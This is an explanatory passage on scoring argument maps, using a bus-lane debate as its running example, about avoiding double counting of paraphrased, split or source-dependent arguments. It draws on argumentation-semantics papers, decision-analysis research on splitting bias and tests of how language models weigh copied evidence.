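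## Dividing a debate into arguments without counting one twice

The combining rules need a list of arguments, so someone must first decide where one argument ends and the next begins. Suppose a language model reads the minutes of a public meeting about the bus lane. One resident said that ridership rose after a similar lane opened elsewhere. Another said that when a city much like this one put in a lane, more people took the bus. Both were referring to the same city and rise in ridership. If the model lists the two remarks separately, with a strength of 0.6 each, it counts the strongest argument for the claim twice.

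Dividing an argument can have a similar effect. The rise in the other city could appear on the map as two arguments, one that weekday ridership rose and one that weekend ridership rose. Raters who gave the whole argument 0.6 might well give each half 0.5, since a rise on weekdays alone still looks like decent evidence.

| Map | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five arguments | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
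| Strongest pro split into halves at 0.5 each | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase of the strongest pro added at 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The verdict rises although nobody has learned anything new about bus lanes. The verdict moves least under DF-QuAD because the pooled strength of the pros can't exceed 1, so with the cons at 0.70, paraphrases can't raise it above 0.65. The other two rules have no such limit. Five statements of the same fact give a verdict of 0.95 under quadratic energy and 0.999 under log-odds.

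However, DF-QuAD would give the same 0.63 if the added argument were a separate study of a different city, which ought to count for much more than a paraphrase.

### A test for whether a second argument is new

If the score is a probability, Nair's formula provides a test, because it counts a second piece of evidence only for what it adds to the first. A paraphrase adds nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4. The ratios of the weekday and weekend halves must multiply to 4, the ratio of the whole argument. If the halves are equal, each has a ratio of 2, which corresponds to a strength of 0.33, well below the 0.5 that seemed natural. The strength for each half that leaves the verdict unchanged also depends on the rule. It is 0.37 under DF-QuAD and 0.30 under quadratic energy.

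In everyday terms, the question is whether someone who fully accepted one argument would learn anything from the other that bears on the claim. Wording is a poor guide to this. "The lane on Mill Road brought more riders" and "The lane on Hill Road brought more riders" differ by one letter but report two facts. (Both facts might come from one faulty passenger count, but that needs a different correction.)

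Whether two arguments count as the same can also depend on the root claim. The similarity measure in *Similarity notions in bipolar abstract argumentation* compares arguments only on the aspects that matter in a given context. For example, an argument based on a survey of riders and one based on a survey of shopkeepers are different on a map about future ridership, but nearly the same on a map about whether the city consulted enough people.

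### How people weigh divided items

Decision analysts ran into this problem when they asked people to weigh goals. In multi-criteria decision analysis, a group divides a decision into objectives and those into measurable attributes, then gives each a weight, usually making the weights add up to 1. An objective's total weight shouldn't depend on how many attributes the group divides it into.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people trees with three objectives, specified by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts specified in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that derived the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues explain that spelling out an attribute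 makes it more salient and easier to bring to mind.

Experiments have repeatedly found this splitting bias. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, identified fifteen studies of hierarchy-related biases. All five that focused on splitting reported different weights for split and unsplit objectives. Most participants in this literature were students facing hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues also analysed 61 real environmental and energy cases. The structure of the objectives tree seemed to affect the weights there too, especially where some branches had more sub-objectives than others. But comparing different decisions can't show how the same people would have assigned weights with a different tree.

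One explanation for the splitting bias is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) uses this explanation in a model for estimating and correcting the bias. Suppose someone thinks safety deserves 60% of the weight and cost 40%, but moves only halfway there from an equal split. Safety gets 55%. If safety is instead split into two attributes worth 30% each, the person starts with 33% on each of the three attributes. Moving halfway to 30% leaves each safety attribute with about 32%, for a combined weight of about 63%.

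Not everyone behaves this way. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, criticizes earlier experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In one example, an objective's weight averaged about 0.5 when participants weighed it whole, but its four attributes together averaged 0.64. One participant in that group gave it 0.77 whole and 0.79 divided. In other cases, dividing an attribute lowered its weight, which *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) also reports. Pöyhönen suggests that people mostly choose numbers to show a ranking. If so, a rater who thinks the weekday rise is slightly weaker evidence than the whole rise will move one step down the scale, from 0.6 to 0.5, however much evidence the other half contains.

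Warning people about weighting biases does not always prevent them. Pöyhönen's small experiments suggested that a better understanding of the method can reduce the biases. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case about regulating a lake and river, with local residents and students as participants. Marttunen and colleagues cite that study as one of two in which the bias appeared even though participants were told to avoid it.

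People make a related mistake when they judge probabilities directly. According to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994), people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event tends to seem more probable, which is called the unpacking effect. In one of their experiments, Stanford students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. On the bus-lane map, "construction will drive riders away" might similarly get a lower score than "closed stops, detours or delays during construction will drive riders away".

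Splitting may distort the result more on an argument map than in these experiments. When weights must add up to 1, a divided item can gain only what the others lose, and a rater who sees all the items has a chance to notice the double counting. Scores on an argument map have no fixed total. A language model that scores each argument in a separate prompt can count the rise in ridership twice, even without any psychological bias, because each prompt contains only one half of the divided argument.

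### Discounting overlap instead of merging

Many arguments overlap only partly, which makes them harder to deal with than exact paraphrases, which can be deleted. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the debate site Argüman. Someone wrote that immortality can't be ruled out, since not all people have died. One reply was that nobody has lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to either unless medicine makes dramatic discoveries about ageing. Another was that everyone in history has eventually died, and far fewer people are alive now than have died, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking.

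Both replies rely on the same inference from past deaths to future ones, so counting each in full would count that inference twice. But if they were merged into one argument, an objection to one would weaken both. Another participant objected that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This answers the reply about a shrinking possibility, but it doesn't clearly apply to the reply about living to 150, which concerns only what we should expect.

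The size of that error depends on the combining rule. Amgoud and colleagues use the weighted h-categorizer, a rule for maps that contain only attacks:

final strength = base score / (1 + sum of the attackers' final strengths)

Base scores come from votes. The reply about living to 150 has two votes, so it starts at 1, and the objection has none, so it starts at 0.5. A merged argument with a base score of 1 would drop to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, even though nobody had objected to its more popular half.

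Their alternative is to keep the arguments separate and count only what each one adds. This takes a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair, and also a score for how much an argument shares with several others at once. The novelty of an argument c, given arguments a and b, is

novelty = 1 − s(c, a) − s(c, b) + s(c, {a, b})

The last term restores what c shares with both a and b, which the formula has subtracted twice. This term can't be calculated from pairwise scores alone. For example, suppose three arguments have three premises each, and every pair has one premise in common. If all three share the same premise, they contain seven different premises in total. If each pair shares a different premise, they contain only six, so the group should count for less.

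The discounting rule ranks the attackers from strongest to weakest and multiplies each one's strength by its novelty relative to the stronger ones. It satisfies redundancy freeness, the principle that an attacker must leave the score unchanged if it has no novelty given the other attackers that are at least as strong. In the mortality debate, the claim that immortality is possible has three attackers, two of which are the replies about past deaths. The claim scores 0.324 when similarity is ignored, 0.416 under the discounting rule, and 0.394 and 0.406 under two other methods in the paper.

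Amgoud and colleagues assumed the similarity scores in this example, and the scores can't all be right under their own definition. The reply about living to 150 has a similarity of 0.9 with the reply about a shrinking possibility and 0.5 with the third attacker. At least 0.4 of its content must therefore be common to all three, but the other two have a similarity of only 0.1 in the example. Correcting this to 0.4 barely changes the result, which stays at 0.42. But specialists assigned inconsistent scores to just three pairs, so a model that scores hundreds of pairs one at a time will probably produce many inconsistencies.

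Discounting for similarity also does not correct for splitting. The weekday and weekend halves have no passengers in common, so a similarity measure could reasonably treat both as entirely new, and the log-odds verdict would stay at 0.90. The error is that the two halves together got more strength than the whole, and the way to detect it is to rate the whole.

### Which duplicate should lose strength

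When two arguments make the same point but have different scores, the map-maker must choose which score to use. For example, a single attacker at full strength reduces a claim with a base score of 1 to 0.50. If a copy of that attacker is added with a strength of only 0.15, the discounting rule ignores the copy, and the claim stays at 0.50. Another method in the 2018 paper averages the strengths of the two attackers, so the claim rises to 0.63. The extra attack has then helped the claim, which violates the principle of monotony.

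Amgoud and colleagues think either result can be appropriate. If the scores measure the credibility of sources, the more credible source should prevail. If they come from votes, averaging may be better, because wording alone can get one version of an argument more votes than another.

The same distinction applies to the bus lane. Suppose the original got 0.6 and the paraphrase got 0.4. If two equally careful raters were judging the same fact, 0.5 is probably a better estimate than either score, and the log-odds verdict should fall from 0.80 to 0.75. But if the 0.6 reflects the other city's published figures and the 0.4 reflects a resident's vague memory of them, the memory is no reason to trust the figures less.

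*A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) makes this choice a separate step. An adjustment function first reduces the attackers' strengths to allow for overlap. A second function then combines the adjusted strengths, and a third applies the result to the claim's base score. If two identical arguments have strengths of 1 and 0.6, their adjusted strengths total 1 when the redundant strength is taken from the weaker argument, 0.6 when it is taken from the stronger one, and 0.8 when the averaging method takes it from both.

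The separation makes faults in a method easier to find. The averaging method changes strengths even when no arguments overlap, and it can let a worthless argument affect the result. For example, two identical attackers at full strength correctly count as one, leaving a claim with a base score of 1 at 0.50. Adding an unrelated attacker with a strength of 0 then lowers the claim to 0.40.

Amgoud and David's own functions avoid this. They put the arguments in order and discount each one by its highest similarity to any earlier argument. This method needs only pairwise similarity scores, but it misses some redundancy. If half of an argument repeats one earlier argument and the other half repeats another, the argument adds nothing new but still keeps half its strength.

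An earlier function, from Amgoud and David's *An Adjustment Function for Dealing with Similarities* (2020), treats similar arguments as if they attacked each other, with their similarity as the weight of the attack. The paper's example has two arguments about carbon emissions, one for reducing distant imports and one for increasing local trade. Both lose strength, and neither ever falls to zero. The paper presents this as a way to share the burden, but the total discount is too small. If the bus-lane argument and its paraphrase both start at 0.6, each ends at 0.42, and together they still count for more than one argument at 0.6. The verdict would be 0.60 under DF-QuAD, 0.71 under quadratic energy and 0.86 under log-odds, instead of the original 0.59, 0.63 and 0.80. The 2021 paper leaves for future work the "fair" functions that would remove exactly the redundant amount.

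### Measuring similarity and counting points

All these methods need similarity scores, and different tools can give very different scores to the same pair of texts. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (David, Delobelle and Mailly, 2026) compares "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" with "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo". People rated their similarity at 0.630 on average. SBERT, a widely used model for comparing sentences, gave 0.985, and ChatGPT-4o gave 0.400.

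A disagreement as large as 0.985 versus 0.400 over similarity would matter on a map. Suppose a new pro with a strength of 0.6 overlaps with the argument about the similar lane. At a similarity of 0.985, the new pro's strength falls to 0.009 and the log-odds verdict stays at 0.80. At 0.400, its strength falls only to 0.36, and the verdict rises to 0.89.

David and colleagues' method translates each text into logical clauses, compares the clauses, and combines the results, weighted by importance. It gave 0.628, almost exactly the human average. But they chose the weights by hand and put 90% on the clause about who teases whom. Equal weights on the three clauses would have given 0.86. They say that a few examples are not a formal evaluation.

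The method also compares premises and conclusions separately, which helps find duplicates. In another example, two arguments have premises about a dog and a monkey teasing each other. The conclusion of one is that the animals are playing, and the conclusion of the other is that they may be in conflict. The premises have a similarity of 0.913 and the conclusions 0.653. A tool that compared mainly the premises might merge two arguments that belong on opposite sides of a map.

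*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) likewise separates premises from conclusions. A language model extracts both, and a second model judges whether one statement implies another. Two premises count as the same only if each implies the other. The similarity of two arguments is a weighted average of the share of premises they have in common and the share of logical consequences their conclusions have in common. Under this method, "The earth is round" has one basic consequence, itself. "The earth is round and blue" has four, one of which is that the earth is round, so the two conclusions have a similarity of 0.25.

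Heldring and Torres wanted to avoid a mistake they found in GPT-4o mini. When they asked it how far a reference argument overlapped logically with each of two others, it scored an argument from a different domain, which shared only an abstract idea of necessity, above one on the same topic. Their method beat standard text representations at classifying arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, but that doesn't show how many duplicates it would find in a debate or how many distinct arguments it would wrongly merge. Both chatbots in these examples are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their mistakes are more useful as test cases than as estimates of current error rates.

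Even a very accurate duplicate detector can do harm on a large map, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of arguments. A hundred arguments form 4,950 pairs. If only 30 of them are real duplicates and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 49 false matches, more than there are real duplicates.

Counting how often people make a point raises a similar difficulty. In key point analysis, which IBM researchers introduced in 2020, a system writes a short list of points and matches each comment to the points it makes. Each point then gets a count, such as "construction will drive riders away: 500 comments".

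Suppose that 500 of 1,000 comments mention construction and 50 mention the free fares in the other city. The system finds 90% of the comments that make a point, but also wrongly matches 5% of those that don't. It will report about 475 comments on construction, which is close, and about 93 on free fares, which is nearly twice the true number. Construction will then appear about five times as common as free fares, when it is really ten times as common. If someone checks a random sample by hand and estimates both error rates, the counts can be corrected. For free fares, subtracting the 50 false matches expected if nobody had made the point, then dividing the result by 0.90 − 0.05, gives about 50.

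The number of comments that repeat an argument should affect its score only if the score measures popularity. If the score is a probability, another comment should change the score only if it adds a new observation. This applies whether people repeated the point by chance or as part of a campaign.

### Checking a map for double counting

A map-maker can combine these methods in the following procedure.

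1. Write out the premises and conclusion of each argument. "A similar lane worked" and "other cities show that lanes work" are hard to compare until it is clear which cities they mean.

2. Compare every pair of arguments that support the same claim, and every pair that attack it. The bus-lane map has only four such pairs. A map with ten pros and five cons has 55, and there a language model can propose matches for a person to confirm. For each pair, ask whether someone who accepted one argument would learn anything relevant from the other, then ask again in the opposite direction.

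3. If the answer is no both ways, keep one argument and record the other wordings beneath it. Average the scores if they are repeated ratings of the same thing, and keep the better-sourced score if they reflect sources of different quality. Store the number of people who made the point separately.

4. If the arguments overlap only in part, keep both, so that an objection can attack one without the other. Rate the stronger argument first, then rate the other for someone who already accepts it.

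5. Look for arguments that are pieces of a larger one, such as the weekday and weekend rises. Ask raters to score the whole before they see the pieces. Then lower the scores of the pieces until they have the same effect as the whole under the chosen combining rule.

6. Test the detector by planting known cases. Add twenty paraphrases of arguments already on the map, and twenty arguments that use similar words to make a different point. Count how many paraphrases it misses and how many distinct arguments it merges, then remove the planted items.

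7. Calculate the verdict twice, once with all the doubtful pairs merged and once with them separate. If the only doubt on the bus-lane map is whether the two residents meant the same city, the log-odds verdict is 0.80 if they did and 0.94 if they meant different cities with equally good evidence. Asking them would settle it. Until someone does, the map should show both numbers.

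## Allowing for arguments that share a source or an assumption

The rise in ridership in the other city can enter the map more than once. Suppose a transport charity recommends lanes like the one the city is planning, and its only evidence is that rise. The recommendation isn't a paraphrase of the argument already on the map, but anyone who hears it can infer that ridership rose. On its own, it therefore deserves the same likelihood ratio of 4 as the rise. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16 and raises the log-odds verdict from 0.80 to 0.94. The correct combined ratio is still 4, because once the charity had seen the rise, it would have made the same recommendation whether or not the ridership claim is true.

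### When to multiply likelihood ratios

Nair's rule of counting a second piece of evidence only for what it adds to the first comes from the way probabilities combine. For a claim H and two pieces of evidence E and E′,

P(E and E′ | H) = P(E | H) × P(E′ | H and E)

P(E and E′ | not H) = P(E | not H) × P(E′ | not H and E)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the pair, which is the ratio of E multiplied by a second factor, P(E′ | H and E) / P(E′ | not H and E). For the charity's recommendation, that factor is 1. The factor equals the separate ratio of E′ if E and E′ are conditionally independent, meaning that learning E leaves the probability of E′ unchanged both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, multiplying the separate ratios gives the right answer only by coincidence.

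Conditionally independent arguments can still tend to agree. Careful passenger counts in two cities will both tend to be high if bus lanes work and low if they don't. The counts are not conditionally independent if their errors are correlated, for example because both cities bought the same faulty counting machines.

The wording of two reports can't show whether they are independent. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two reports that both answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. If the two are independent, it is 0.845. Someone who sees only the reports has to give the same probability in both cases, so they must be off by at least 0.07 in one of them. A map-maker therefore needs to know where each argument came from.

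### When arguments are partly dependent

Sharing a source doesn't always make the second argument worthless. Two analysts who read the same passenger data can each notice something the other missed. For one simple kind of partial dependence there is an exact correction. Take k signals of equal strength whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another. Then

combined log-odds = sum of the separate log-odds / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

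In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) trace the correction to a 1985 paper by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. The correction works because averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. The average of k signals with pairwise correlation r has a variance 1 + (k − 1)r times as large as the average of k independent signals, so it is weaker evidence by the same factor.

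Suppose five arguments each favour a claim by 3 to 1, and the claim starts at even odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. With r = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the five arguments count as only 5/3 of an independent argument. The odds are then about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

| Correlation of errors | Odds from 5 arguments at 3:1 | Probability | Odds from 20 arguments at 3:1 | Probability |
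|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 0.996 | 3.5 billion | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.98 | 1,950 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.92 | 27 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.86 | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |

Even a small correlation between arguments matters when a map has many of them. At r = 0.5, the odds can't rise above 9 to 1, however many arguments are added.

The formula assumes that the signals are normally distributed with the same spread whether the claim is true or false, that they are equally strong, and that every pair has the same correlation. Real arguments seldom meet these assumptions. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each correct 65% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. The larger difficulty is finding r, because a single debate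 doesn't show how often such arguments are wrong at the same time.

Uncertainty about a source's reliability has a similar effect. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) uses a model in which observations from one source are independent only if we already know how reliable that source is. For example, suppose a forecaster is right 75% of the time on average but might be much better or worse than that (a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1). The first forecast in favour of a claim multiplies its odds by 3, the second by only 2, and the third by 5/3, so together they multiply the odds by 10 instead of 27. The later forecasts add less because, if the forecaster is bad, all three forecasts are bad.

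### When arguments are worth more together

Dependence can also make a pair of arguments stronger than the product of their ratios. Suppose there was a 20% chance that fuel prices would jump in the other city in the year its lane opened, and that a jump would have raised bus ridership with or without the lane. Without a jump, ridership was certain to rise if the claim is true and had a 1 in 16 chance of rising if it is false. The probability of a rise is then 1 if the claim is true and 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25 if it is false, so the ratio is again 4.

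Now someone adds that ridership on the city's other routes stayed flat, which rules out the jump in fuel prices. That fact alone has a ratio of 1, because fuel prices have nothing to do with whether bus lanes work. But together the two facts have a ratio of 16, and the log-odds verdict should rise to 0.94. A map-maker who rated the flat routes separately would give them no weight and leave them out.

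A contradiction between sources can also carry more weight when one depends on the other. If a newspaper nearly always repeats the city's press releases, its disagreement with one of them is more striking than disagreement from a paper that never reads them. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues proved in 2020 that dependent sources can give more support than independent ones when their reports conflict or when some reports are missing. Their lay participants accepted the assumptions behind this result but didn't apply the result when they judged probabilities.

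### Chains of steps

Some arguments are chains in which every step has to hold. The bus lane will bring in riders only if drivers stay out of it, the buses get faster, the timetable reflects the time saved, people hear about it, and enough of them switch. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.33.

That product is correct only if the steps are independent. Otherwise, the probability of each step has to be estimated on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. For example, a city that keeps its lane clear is probably run well enough to fix the timetable too. If the probabilities estimated this way are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, the product is 0.62. Dependence can also lower the product, for instance if the cameras that keep drivers out use up the money for publicity.

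*Multiple stage fallacy* describes how, in August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, but the mistake was to keep the last stages at 50% after Trump had passed the earlier ones.

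The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he explains that people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had succeeded. They are also reluctant to give a stage a probability as high as 0.95, so dividing almost any outcome into enough stages can make it look improbable. A slide in a debate about the origin of COVID-19 showed many stages multiplied in this way. A list may also include stages that the outcome doesn't need.

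Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is provably correct when the probabilities are conditional, and that people often overrate long chains. A chain can't be more probable than its least probable step, yet added detail can make a story more convincing. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* compares "Harris becomes president" with "Biden is removed from office and Harris becomes president". The second can't be more likely, because it is one of several ways for the first to happen. Someone judging the bus-lane chain by how plausible its steps sound would probably say 0.9, which is much too high even with the generous numbers.

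Both objections are sound, and they concern different errors. A practical check is to ask for the conditional probabilities and, separately, for the probability of the whole chain. If someone gives conditional probabilities that multiply to 33% but puts the whole chain at 60%, one of the answers needs to change.

Lists of alternative routes create the opposite problem. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many ways for something to happen can make it look almost certain. Treating dependent routes as independent adds to the error. If five routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all work or fail together.

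If strengths are read as chances of being sound, DF-QuAD's pooling makes the same independence assumption. The three pros pool to 0.88, but if a weaker pro were never sound without the stronger ones, the chance that at least one was sound would be 0.6. With the cons still at 0.70, the verdict would fall from 0.59 to 0.45, changing the label from true to false.

### Whether people notice a shared source

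Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In the correlated version, participants saw computer A's signal and three averages, each of A's signal and one other computer's. If A's signal is 100 and the other three are 20, participants see 100, 60, 60 and 60. Those numbers average 70, but the four original signals average 40.

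On a scale where 0 means a correct estimate and 1 means ignoring the correlation completely, the median participant scored 0.68, against 0.05 for a control group that saw the signals separately. Raising the stakes lowered the median only to 0.65. A simpler version of the task lowered it to 0.00, and directing people's attention to the underlying signals also had large effects. Enke and Zimmermann also found large differences between people. Participants could mostly do the arithmetic, so a map that displays the original sources may prevent some of the error.

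Displaying the sources doesn't always lead readers to discount arguments that share one. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles citing four different experts and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the group given four experts was 15 points more confident in the economy than the third group, and the group given one expert cited four times was 13 points more confident.

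Participants were good at recalling which experts they had read about, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. They might have assumed that four journalists would each have checked the expert's credentials, which would make the repetition some evidence. But the result was much the same when the articles were student essays, and when people had to identify the sources before giving their opinion. Across these three experiments, the one-expert and four-expert groups differed by about 2 points on average, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. People may therefore have discounted the repeated source a little, though far less than they should have.

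In a fourth experiment, the effect appeared even when participants had just said that independent sources were more believable. But Yousif and colleagues found that people discounted repetition when the information was something a person could witness directly. Perhaps people recognise hearsay more easily when it is about a car crash than when it is about an economy.

### Tests of language models on copied sources

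Language models make the same mistake when nobody tells them about the copying. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had little to go on except the news reports in the prompt. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted 6% and 21% of the claims after reading one report. When they instead read three identical reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report.

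A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, compared with 64% after a single report without it. That is an overcorrection, because finding two reprints of a story is no reason to trust the original less.

Rewording makes copies harder to recognise. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of one document reversed 70–77% of the answers, and distinct documents reversed 63–68%. When an answer changed, it took about two paraphrases, compared with about one and a half distinct documents. The models therefore gave each paraphrase somewhat less weight than a distinct document, but still far too much.

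A model may also recognise a shared source and still count it twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this on medical trials that had produced more than one paper. When asked which of two new papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts for each of three topics. In separate prompts that asked it to weigh the evidence, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration every time. It did not do this with exact repeats. Three topics are a small sample, but some smaller models showed the same gap.

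The best models can make the correction when the prompt states the dependence. Shao and colleagues built problems in which two sources each gave three reports, and the prompt stated the reliability of the reports and the correlation between reports from the same source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but 3 of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three reports as worth 2.9 independent ones when they were worth only one. These results don't show that the strongest models would find the shared sources in a public debate, where the correlations aren't given.

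Using a model to write or read the arguments adds another source of dependence. Bara had a small Claude model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos. When the model read one memo 32 times, treating the estimates as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Based on the correlations Bara measured, the 32 readings carried about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Treating the estimates as independent worked well when 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos.

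Using different models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this overlap is larger between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Ten pros from three chatbots may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent arguments would.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose the travel-time model on the bus-lane map was fitted to passenger data from the other city, so the two strongest pros partly depend on each other. A map-maker could handle this in several ways, some of which need much more information than others.

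| Remedy | What someone must supply for ten pros | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count each source once | A source label for each argument | Ignores whatever a source's later arguments add |
| Score each group jointly | One likelihood ratio per group | Needs a new score whenever someone disputes a member |
| Build a Bayesian network | About 40 probabilities if all ten share one assumption | Nobody has measured most of the probabilities |
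| Use a Choquet integral | Up to 1,023 group weights | Too many weights to judge by hand |

Counting each source once is the easiest correction. On the bus-lane map, it keeps the similar lane, drops the travel-time model and lowers the log-odds verdict from 0.80 to 0.57. It is exactly right for copies but discards evidence when the arguments are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to count each source once on reports that shared a source label but had independent errors. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed it perfectly, which added 0.044 to their expected Brier scores, about a third of the error that even a perfect forecaster would have had. For Haiku, which was overcounting, the same instruction cut the error by 0.030 when the reports were copies.

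The labels also have to be right. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the wording of the evidence fixed and changed only how they divided it into records. Across four small open models, wrongly splitting one source into several raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate sources lowered their influence by 9 to 32.

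Software can find some of the copies. Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each detected chain of copies, which reduced the share of copied false claims the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points. Their text-matching detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none that a language model had reworded, so someone still has to trace the sources on an AI-written map.

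Joint scoring keeps the partial information that an overlapping argument adds. A rater considers the rise elsewhere and the model's forecast together and judges how many times more probable the pair is if the claim is true than if it is false. The answer might be 6, which lies between 4 (the forecast adds nothing) and 12 (the two are independent), and the verdict would be 0.67. This takes a single judgment and also works for arguments that are stronger together, but a reader can no longer change one argument's number and see how the verdict changes. Krishna and colleagues tested a related instruction, to combine evidence by trial, on two topics. It stopped GPT-5.5 from double counting in both, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to independent trials, but two small models kept double counting.

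A Bayesian network represents the shared cause explicitly. It is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For example, all three pros on the bus-lane map may assume that drivers will stay out of the lane. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they will, and the evidence from elsewhere doesn't change that figure. If they do, the pros count in full and the probability is 0.80. If they don't, only the cons count and the probability is 0.125. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.125, or about 0.60. A resident who expects better enforcement can change the 70% and see the effect on all three arguments at once.

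The same kind of diagram can represent free fares, flat ridership on other routes, a source of unknown reliability or a chain of steps. The number of probabilities it needs depends on how many causes each fact has. A yes-or-no fact with two yes-or-no causes needs four, but one with ten causes needs 1,024 unless the map-maker assumes a simpler pattern.

Amgoud (2020), in *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral*, keeps the ordinary argument map and gives a weight to every group of arguments. In one example, someone expects a novel to be boring because it resembles another boring novel. Both books have green covers, and both covers show a dove. Each similarity has a weight of 0.7, but the two together have a weight of only 0.75 because both concern the cover. A green cover and a shared author together have a weight of 0.9. A Choquet integral uses these weights to combine the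 arguments' strengths, in place of simple addition. It multiplies the strength that all the arguments reach by the weight of the whole group, then adds each further increase in strength multiplied by the weight of the arguments that reach it.

On the bus-lane map, the pros have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If each group's weight equals the number of arguments in it, the total is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.5, the same as adding the strengths. If the similar lane and the travel-time model together count as only 1.2 arguments, and all three pros as 2.2, the total falls to 1.1 and the quadratic energy verdict drops from 0.63 to 0.52. But even three arguments form seven groups, each needing its own weight. The weights also show how much arguments overlap but not why, so they don't show what would change if the shared source proved wrong.

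A map-maker can often avoid the more laborious methods by calculating the verdict twice, as with doubtful duplicates. For the travel-time model, the verdict is 0.80 if the two pros are independent and 0.57 if their shared source counts once. Unless the two pros conflict or strengthen each other, the true value should lie between these figures, so a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is more likely than not needs no better estimate of the overlap. A reader who will act only above 70% does need a better estimate, and could start by asking the modellers how much of their data came from the other city.

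## Wording the question and assigning the weights

The strengths on the bus-lane map run from 0.4 to 0.6. They could have come from a transport planner, a vote among residents, a language model, or a programmer who needed a number to make the software run. A combining rule treats numbers from all these sources alike, although they measure different things.

| Source of the weight | What it measures | Main weakness |
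|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | One person's judgment of how strongly the argument bears on the claim | Few experts have a record to check it against |
| User votes | How many people like the argument | Turnout and good phrasing raise it |
| Ranking | Which arguments someone prefers | Gives an order but no distances |
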